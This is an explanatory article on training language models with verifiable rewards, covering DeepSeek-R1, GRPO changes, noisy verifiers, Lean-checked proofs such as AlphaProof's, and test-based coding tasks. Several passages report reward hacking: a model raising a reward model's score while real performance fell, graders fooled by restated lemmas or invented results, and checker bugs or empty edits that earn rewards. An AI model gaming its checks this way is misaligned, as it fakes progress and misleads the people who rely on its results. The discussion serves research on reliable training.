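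Developers therefore have to match problems to the model and replace them as it improves. They can filter a large collection by the model's current success rate, start with easier problems, or give hints as Zelikman and colleagues did. They can also start with a better base model. DeepSeek's team first tried this kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it consistently failed to raise their AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

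The team concluded that the base model must be large enough, but its own results suggest that a small model can also learn this way if earlier training has made it good enough at the subject. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a successful run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model of the same small size that its developer had specialised in mathematics. After the run, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

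### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues described the best-documented large example of this training in *Nature* in September 2025. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They first produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. They instructed it only to reason first, then answer, and to mark off the two parts.

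The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the stored one or, for programs, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model marked off its reasoning as instructed. Neither depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

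Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. During training, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average of the people who take the competition. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the trained model's accuracy to 86.7%. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, so on problems of that difficulty the model had successes to learn from at the outset.

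The reasoning also became much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Part of the improvement depended on allowing longer attempts. When the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. A length limit can cause false fails, since it cuts off some attempts that would have ended correctly.

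Guo and colleagues say the model developed these habits by itself. Nobody wrote examples of them for this stage, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a great deal of written-out reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Partly to address this concern, the team also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released o1, the first of the long-reasoning models. Qwen2-Math-7B improved too, so copying from long-reasoning models is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The result doesn't settle the dispute over whether the training created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable, which needs other evidence.

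R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek-R1 was the finished product, and the team made it in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The team produced them by selecting correct answers from R1-Zero and having people and another model rewrite them.
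2. Apply reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. Have the resulting model attempt many more problems, keep the correct attempts, and fine-tune the base model on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, now with rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for general requests. A reward model is a model trained on preferences between answers to score new ones.

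The scores after each stage show what it contributed:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
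| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Training on a few thousand readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but left it well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made up most of the difference. Stage 3 is large-scale expert iteration. The base model, fine-tuned on the kept attempts and the other examples, scored higher than the model that had produced the attempts. The final model, R1, scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero, so making the reasoning readable may have lowered performance.

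Checked attempts can also train other models. For a small model, distillation from a strong one can work far better than the loop itself. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the 800,000 examples from stage 3 brought it to 72.6% on the AIME, while more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought a base model of the same size to only 47.0%.

The computing was cheap by industry standards. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for both models together, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of pretraining the base model, which the method required.

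### Tasks without a reliable reward

Guo and colleagues expect this training to carry machines past human ability on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. They are much more cautious about tasks that lack such a verifier, such as writing. They could not find a dependable rule for scoring them, and a reward model is open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one of their runs, the reward model's helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

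They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, argues that even this limited use was feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust. For tasks with no reliable signal, the team relied mostly on examples that people had written or checked. Guo and colleagues call scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks an open challenge.

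They also avoided reward models within mathematics. One idea was to score each step of a solution as well as its final answer, to help separate good steps from detours. The team gave this up because steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and the model can easily exploit a judge that is itself a model. Checking only the final answer gave less detail but was more useful because it was more reliable.

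A verifier must also be fast, because reinforcement learning needs millions of checks. The tests for realistic software projects took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them when training R1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The gain was much larger in competition mathematics, where the score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%.

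### Changes to GRPO since DeepSeek-R1

Later work still compares attempts within a group but changes much of the rest of the training method. Many of the changes come from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO to train models on mathematics before other subjects, trains only on groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong would contribute nothing, so dropping them fills each update with useful examples. The developer still has to generate and check each group to find out whether it is mixed.

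DAPO also sets a higher limit on how much more probable a token may become. If the limit is 20% for every token, one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before training stops rewarding further increases, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. This favours what the model already tends to write. A higher limit lets unusual steps become common faster when they lead to right answers, which is why *AgentMath* (2025), a method for training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, adopts it.

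Both papers also remove the penalty for drifting from the reference model, to encourage exploration. DeepSeek had already weakened this penalty by reducing its coefficient β from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 for R1-Zero, and by replacing the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty is most useful when the reward comes from a reward model that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers. A check against a known answer does not have that weakness, so there is less reason to keep the model close to the reference.

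The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each attempt before averaging over attempts, so each token in a failed 10,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed 1,000-token answer. This penalises long wrong answers too lightly, so DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight. *Reasoning Curriculum* also drops the format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration, and rewards only correctness.

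### When the verdicts are wrong

All of this assumes that the verdicts are right. Rad and colleagues worked out what happens to GRPO when they are not. Let TPR be the share of right attempts that the verifier passes and FPR the share of wrong attempts that it passes. False fails lower TPR and false passes raise FPR. Their difference,

J = TPR − FPR,

is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that is no better than a coin toss. A right attempt earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, right attempts have an average advantage that is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, then in the simplest version of the theory it changes over time as

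dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Every other factor is positive while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J decides the direction. Training helps if J is above zero, has no systematic effect if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is below zero. In other words, the verifier must pass right attempts more often than wrong ones.

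This is a surprisingly weak requirement. A verifier that fails 70% of right answers still satisfies it, provided that it passes fewer than 30% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

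| J | False passes | False fails | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, the effect of training reversed at J = 0. When J was just below zero, meaning the verifier was slightly worse than chance, training destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to the theory, such a penalty would stop the decline before accuracy reached zero, but it could not make a misleading verifier useful.

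The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that as long as J is positive, errors affect only how fast the model learns, not how good it finally becomes. The experiment does not establish this, because the models with noisy verdicts were still well behind when training ended. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have finished.

False passes did more harm than false fails at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, citing its formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas imply the opposite, that errors disappear faster when there are no false fails. The equation above better explains the result for a short run. At a success rate of about 13%, σ is roughly 0.19 when 70% of right answers fail and 0.44 when 70% of wrong answers pass, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the false fails.

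Repeated training can work even when most of the attempts kept in the first round are wrong. In the earlier filtering calculation, 1% of all attempts were right and 5% of wrong ones passed, so only 17% of the kept attempts were right. J is 0.95 in that case, so training should still work. Suppose that after each round the model produces right and wrong answers in the same proportion as the attempts kept in that round. The odds of a right answer then rise 20-fold each round, and the share of right answers goes from 1% to 17%, then 80%, then 99%.

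However, this holds only if the verifier errs at random. If it always passes the same 5% of wrong answers, then after one round every wrong answer the model still gives is one that the verifier passes. FPR rises to 100%, J falls to zero, and the share of right answers stays at 17%. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can shift as a model changes, but they kept them fixed in their experiments. Real verifiers often repeat their mistakes, since a test suite that misses a certain bug will miss it in every program that contains it. A value of J measured before training can therefore make a verifier look safer than it is.

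## Mathematics: checking answers and checking proofs

A verifier that keeps making the same mistake can spoil the training loop, so it matters what a passed check in mathematics confirms. That depends on whether developers compare a final answer with a stored one, have a computer check a formal proof line by line, or ask a model to grade a proof written in ordinary language.

### Matching a final answer

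Comparing a model's answer with a stored one takes almost no computing, and DeepSeek scored R1's answers to mathematics problems this way. If the stored answer is right, a match shows that the model's answer is right, but not that its reasoning is sound. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

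Checking only the final answer lets more bad reasoning through when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model solves a problem properly in 1% of attempts and guesses at random in the rest. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about 26% of attempts pass, and about one in 26 of those comes from proper reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, about 1.1% of attempts pass, and about nine in ten of those come from proper reasoning.

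A model's guesses are better than blind ones, because it can often spot a likely answer from small cases without being able to prove it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempt at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 500 candidates for each of the four problems that asked for an answer. The candidates included the right answer for all four, but DeepMind's proof-finding system, AlphaProof, could prove only three.

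Answer matching also doesn't work for a problem that begins "prove that", because the problem already states the conclusion. Much of research mathematics has this form.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a formal language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A proof starts with the statement to be proved as its goal, and each instruction, or tactic, replaces a goal with simpler ones. To prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", one tactic assumes P and Q, and another splits the goal into Q and P. Both follow from the assumption, so no goals remain. Lean then assembles the tactics into a logical argument, and its core program, the kernel, checks that argument against the rules of logic. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean marks the proof as unfinished.

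Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors.

An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. A lucky guess cannot pass, so an invalid proof should be accepted only if the software has a bug. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions one such bug in Lean itself in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). In *NanoProof* (2026), Kripner and Straka found that a program for communicating with Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked all their results as separate files. Such bugs are especially harmful in training because reinforcement learning rewards every proof that exploits them.

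Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate question that needs its own review. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

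People would soon notice that error, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistranslation that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for instance, every conclusion follows from them, and a valid proof needs only a few lines. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected statements like this in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems.

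The risk grows with the number of definitions behind a statement. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

### Automatic formalisation

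People used to translate mathematics into formal languages by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of work and ran to 500,000 lines. Models can now do much of this translation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had produced in 11 days.

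Translating a whole proof is safer than translating only a statement, because Lean rejects a proof that contains a mistake, whereas a mistranslated statement can compile without error. But even a correct formal proof does not show that the written proof it accompanies is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's 2026 result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written argument. This mismatch does not invalidate the formal theorem.

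### Grading a written proof with a model

Most mathematics is written only in ordinary language. A model can grade a proof in this form without translating it into a formal language, even in areas where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. But its verdict is only an estimate, even when the model uses a rubric listing what the proof must contain. One false step can invalidate a proof with hundreds of correct ones, and the grader may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. Jiang and colleagues write that a model's critique is not as strong evidence as a proof checker's verdict.

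AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, shows what can fool a grader. It used a small Gemini model to rank unfinished Lean proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they were. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) examined the top-ranked attempts at a sample of problems the system had failed to solve. These attempts frequently left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Several others relied on "established results" that did not exist. Because the grader had only failed attempts to choose from, the sample can't show how often it would prefer a flawed proof to a sound one. But an attempt could evidently rank first without containing the main idea, and it was rejected as a solution only because Lean requires every gap to be filled.

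Model graders are more convincing when they find errors than when they find none. Torres describes how, in November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had found problems with the help of AI models. A person can examine a step that a model flags as faulty, but if the model finds nothing wrong, the proof may still be faulty and there is no flagged step to examine.

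### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof is the best-known system to have learned mathematics by having Lean check its proofs. Its network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Hubert and colleagues pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, after removing all Lean code. They went through this text roughly 50 times, hiding parts of it to limit overfitting.

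They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Each example paired the state of a proof with the tactic a person had used next. The tactics totalled only about 5 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards, but this was enough for the network to learn Lean's syntax and to estimate roughly how far a proof was from completion.

Reinforcement learning in chess can start every game from the same position, but in mathematics it needs many different statements to prove, and people had translated very few into Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems automatically, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. For problems with an expert translation, the model wrote its own version and AlphaProof tried to prove the two equivalent. The successful translations became new training examples, so Lean helped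 to check translations as well as proofs. The training set eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements by translating each problem in many different ways. On 50 representative IMO problems, its translations were right 60% of the time, ranging from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. This stage used about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

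The main training used another 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. For each attempt, the system chose a statement and decided at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained. A search program tried the suggestions in Lean, discarded the invalid ones, and continued from the most promising positions.

Each tactic subtracted one point from the score, which favoured short proofs. If a goal split into parts that took three and seven steps, its score was −7, the length of the longer branch, rather than −10. This rewarded the system for dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

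The network learned from successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with 10% human examples from Mathlib, but not from failed searches. This is the original form of expert iteration, which uses a search rather than a simple filter. The system prioritised statements it solved only some of the time and allowed longer searches after failures.

Training made the search more successful and more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

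### Why mistranslated statements were still useful

The translator succeeded on 60% of IMO problems, so it must have produced millions of statements that did not match their sources. This did little harm, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, and a proof can be valid even if that statement mistranslates the original problem.

Suppose the translator makes the mistake in Buzzard's example and allows zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaProof cannot prove the resulting statement, but it can disprove it by setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3. The disproof is sound, and the network can learn from it how to look for counterexamples. If AlphaProof could only try to prove statements, every attempt at a false one would fail.

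The same mistake would be harmful with answer matching. If a translator changed "positive" to "non-negative" in a problem but kept the original answer, the verifier would reject correct solutions to the new problem and accept incorrect ones.

Mistranslations still waste computing, because many are trivial problems that the system works on before it sets them aside. They may also leave some subjects with poor practice material. AlphaProof eventually solved 76% of past IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, where the translator was also weakest. Bad translations may be part of the reason, although combinatorics is hard to express in Lean even for people. At the 2024 IMO, experts failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day.

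### Training on variants of a hard problem

AlphaProof could not learn from problems it never solved, so for each one Hubert and colleagues generated easier or related problems and ran the training loop again.

AlphaProof's developers gave Gemini 791 examples of how to vary a problem, such as simplifying it, generalising it, or proposing a lemma that might help. Gemini then produced variants of the target problem, and further variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which gave hundreds of thousands of distinct Lean statements for each target. A copy of AlphaProof trained on these statements alongside the target, and what it learned from the ones it could solve sometimes enabled it to solve the target too. The variants did not have to be true, since AlphaProof could also learn by disproving them.

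The table gives the share of problems solved at different levels of computing per problem:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

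Training on variants added about 15 percentage points to the result of a 12-hour search, but it also used a thousand times as much computing. Increasing the search budget 360-fold added 10 to 12 points, so a much longer search might have achieved some of the same improvement. Even so, the method addresses the shortage of problems at the edge of a model's ability, because it can produce them for almost any target.

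At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean, and two mathematicians gave the proofs full marks under the official rules. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

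### AlphaGeometry's generated proofs

AlphaProof began with a million human problems and had to find its own proofs. The original AlphaGeometry needed no human problems or proofs, because a program generated both. The program drew random points, lines and circles, and a deduction engine worked out facts that followed from the drawing. The program then chose one fact as a theorem and traced back the steps that led to it, which produced a problem together with its proof.

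Some of these proofs used a point that did not appear in the theorem. Finding such a point is often the creative step in a geometry problem, as when a student draws an extra line that makes the solution obvious. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from the generated examples to propose such additions. For a new problem, the model proposes an addition, and the engine derives and checks its consequences.

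This is possible because olympiad geometry fits into a narrow formal language in which a program can derive many facts from a diagram. No comparable program covers all of mathematics, so AlphaProof had to take its starting problems from people. The generated theorems are also limited to what the program can deduce, whereas a problem from a person may need an idea that no existing program could produce.

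### After AlphaProof

Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, a much smaller open system with a design similar to AlphaProof's. They say that Hubert and colleagues did not release AlphaProof's code or training data. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each, compared with more than 96% for AlphaProof, but used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation. The general approach therefore works without Google's resources, although far less well.

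Lean can also give more detailed feedback than a pass or a fail. DeepSeek had abandoned scoring individual steps because it had no reliable way to judge them, but Lean shows where a proof first goes wrong. Kim and Yun (2026) added this information to GRPO in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. In a failed proof, steps before the first error received a better score than the error and everything after it. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F but did not improve on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. The small gain is understandable, since a step can be valid and still not help complete the proof.

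AlphaProof Nexus relies mainly on a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic version, the model writes a proof, Lean returns any error messages, and the model revises. The full version also shares attempts between several copies of the model, ranks the attempts, and can use AlphaProof to fill gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It cost a few hundred dollars per problem, but the researchers note that this excludes the large expense of finding out which problems the system could solve.

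The basic version also solved all nine in a later test. The researchers had picked these problems because the full version solved them, so the comparison does not show that the two versions would do equally well on the whole collection. On two of the problems, the full version was two to five times cheaper. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. A general model that can plan an argument and respond to Lean's errors had become more useful for research problems than a small network trained only to choose tactics.

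Some formal statements again failed to match the original problems. The Lean versions of two Erdős problems used natural density, the limit of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set, where the problems said only "density". After the system proved these versions, the researchers changed the wording to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the system solved the corrected problems too. For 492 conjectures about number sequences that Gemini had translated, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. It then proved 44 conjectures that people later confirmed were correctly translated and new.

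### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Much larger sets of results followed within months. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection from an "internal frontier model" (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The collection contains 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems given to the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, and of L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

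Lean covers only part of this collection. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and it warned in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". It has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean proofs because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would have caught.

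On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as many as all of Mathlib.

Because the proof was so long, it helped that the statement was short and already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them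 have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks and also confirmed the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again produced with Claude, which also passed.

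The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it well. According to Torres, Alpöge published no readable paper and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that are not proved in the guide, and it takes some inputs from the Lean code.

### A check in training and a check on the result

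These projects used Lean for different purposes. During AlphaProof's training, Lean's checks determined what the network learned to imitate. AlphaProof Nexus used Lean's error messages to guide the search for a particular proof, without changing the model's parameters. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community used Lean to confirm a finished result.

A verifier for training must be fast, automatic and hard to exploit, but the statements it checks need not match anything a person meant to ask. Checking a finished result can take much longer. One of Rubinstein's runs took five hours, far too long for training. But the statement must match the intended question exactly, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem leaves that question open.

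Lean's confirmation of a proof is therefore not evidence that the model learned from Lean. The model could have learned to reason through training on final answers or model-graded proofs, and written Lean code only at the end. Millions of lines of valid Lean suggest that the model had a lot of practice with the language, but that practice might have come from imitating existing code, reinforcement learning, or both.

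Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an account of how these models were trained comparable to the one for AlphaProof, so it is not publicly known which problems they practised on, how much of their reward came from Lean, or whether other models graded their written proofs. OpenAI also disclosed little about how it used its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities and Rubinstein's account document the Riemann proof and its checks, but not how Claude was able to find it.

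The companies may also be training new models on these proofs. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis together contain 12 times as many lines as Mathlib, and Lean has checked all of them. A model could learn less from them than the number of lines suggests, since the shorter Riemann proof establishes the same theorems in less than 0.5% of the length.

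## Programming: tests as the check, and how tests fail

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, but a computer can run a program and check the result. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with what a programmer expects. For a function that identifies leap years, the tests might check that 2023 gives "no" and 2024 gives "yes". In training, an attempt typically earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

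An incorrect function can pass both of these tests. One that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year passes, but it is wrong about 1900. One that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for everything else also passes. A test suite checks only the inputs that somebody chose, whereas a Lean proof has to cover every case in the statement.

### From a repository to a verdict

The simplest programming tasks are competition problems, where the model writes one short program. More realistic tasks come from repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code and its history. On GitHub, the main site for sharing them, users report a bug as an "issue", and a programmer proposes a fix as a "pull request", often with new tests. One issue in Django, a Python framework for building websites, concerned a login function that queried the database even when it received no username.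 The fix added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how to turn such a change into a training task:

1. Separate the pull request into the fix and the tests, and return the project to its state before the fix.
2. Build a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the project and all the software it needs.
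3. Run the tests in the sandbox. They must fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. If they don't, an AI agent repairs the set-up.

The model then receives the issue and works in the sandbox as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. When it finishes, a script runs the tests on the edited project.

The Django issue became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each attempt is checked with two kinds of tests, which the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, such as a test that a login without a username sends no query. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, to check that the edit has not broken anything else. The attempt fails if any test fails.

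### Where the tasks come from

Past changes to real projects are the most natural source of tasks. The SWE-rebench V2 collection contains 32,079 such tasks in 20 programming languages. However, this source depends on people having fixed a bug, described it and written a test for it.

SWE-smith, from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, inserts bugs into working projects and keeps those that make an existing test fail. The correct fix is the reverse of the inserted bug, so one project can supply many tasks. SWE-smith has produced 88,130 tasks in eight languages. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 5,016 successful attempts at such tasks. Undoing a small inserted bug is a narrower job than most real changes, which often add features and can be done in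 many valid ways.

A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent and solve small programming puzzles. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the answer is right. For setting a puzzle, the model receives a reward of 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or zero if it never succeeds. This discourages trivial and impossible puzzles. Average scores on separate tests of programming and mathematics rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training used no human-written problems, but the models had already been pretrained on human text and code.

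Public collections now bring many of these sources together. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, combines 23 sets containing about 365,000 tasks. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 28,600 are command-line tasks, and 137,600 are web research questions, many of which a model grades.

Many public tasks were defective. Prime Intellect ran the tests in several collections with the original fix in place, when they should pass. In some cases it also ran them on the unedited code, when they should fail. It removed tasks with broken sandboxes, tasks whose tests gave different results between runs, and tasks that a model could "solve" by doing nothing.

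| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 (99%) |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 (98%) |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 (85%) |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 (47%) |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 (20%) |

The total of 365,000 tasks still includes all 32,079 from SWE-rebench V2, and some other collections had not yet gone through these checks, so the number of dependable tasks is well below the total.

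A task that passes these checks may still be unfair, because its description may not match its tests. The Qwen team found descriptions that referred to private chat discussions and tests that required the original programmer's spelling mistakes. The team built an AI judge that explores each sandbox and rejects such tasks. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two SWE-bench variants and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tasks were also much more common among those the model never solved, so a developer who selects problems by success rate can mistake a broken task for a hard one.

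### Correct solutions that tests reject

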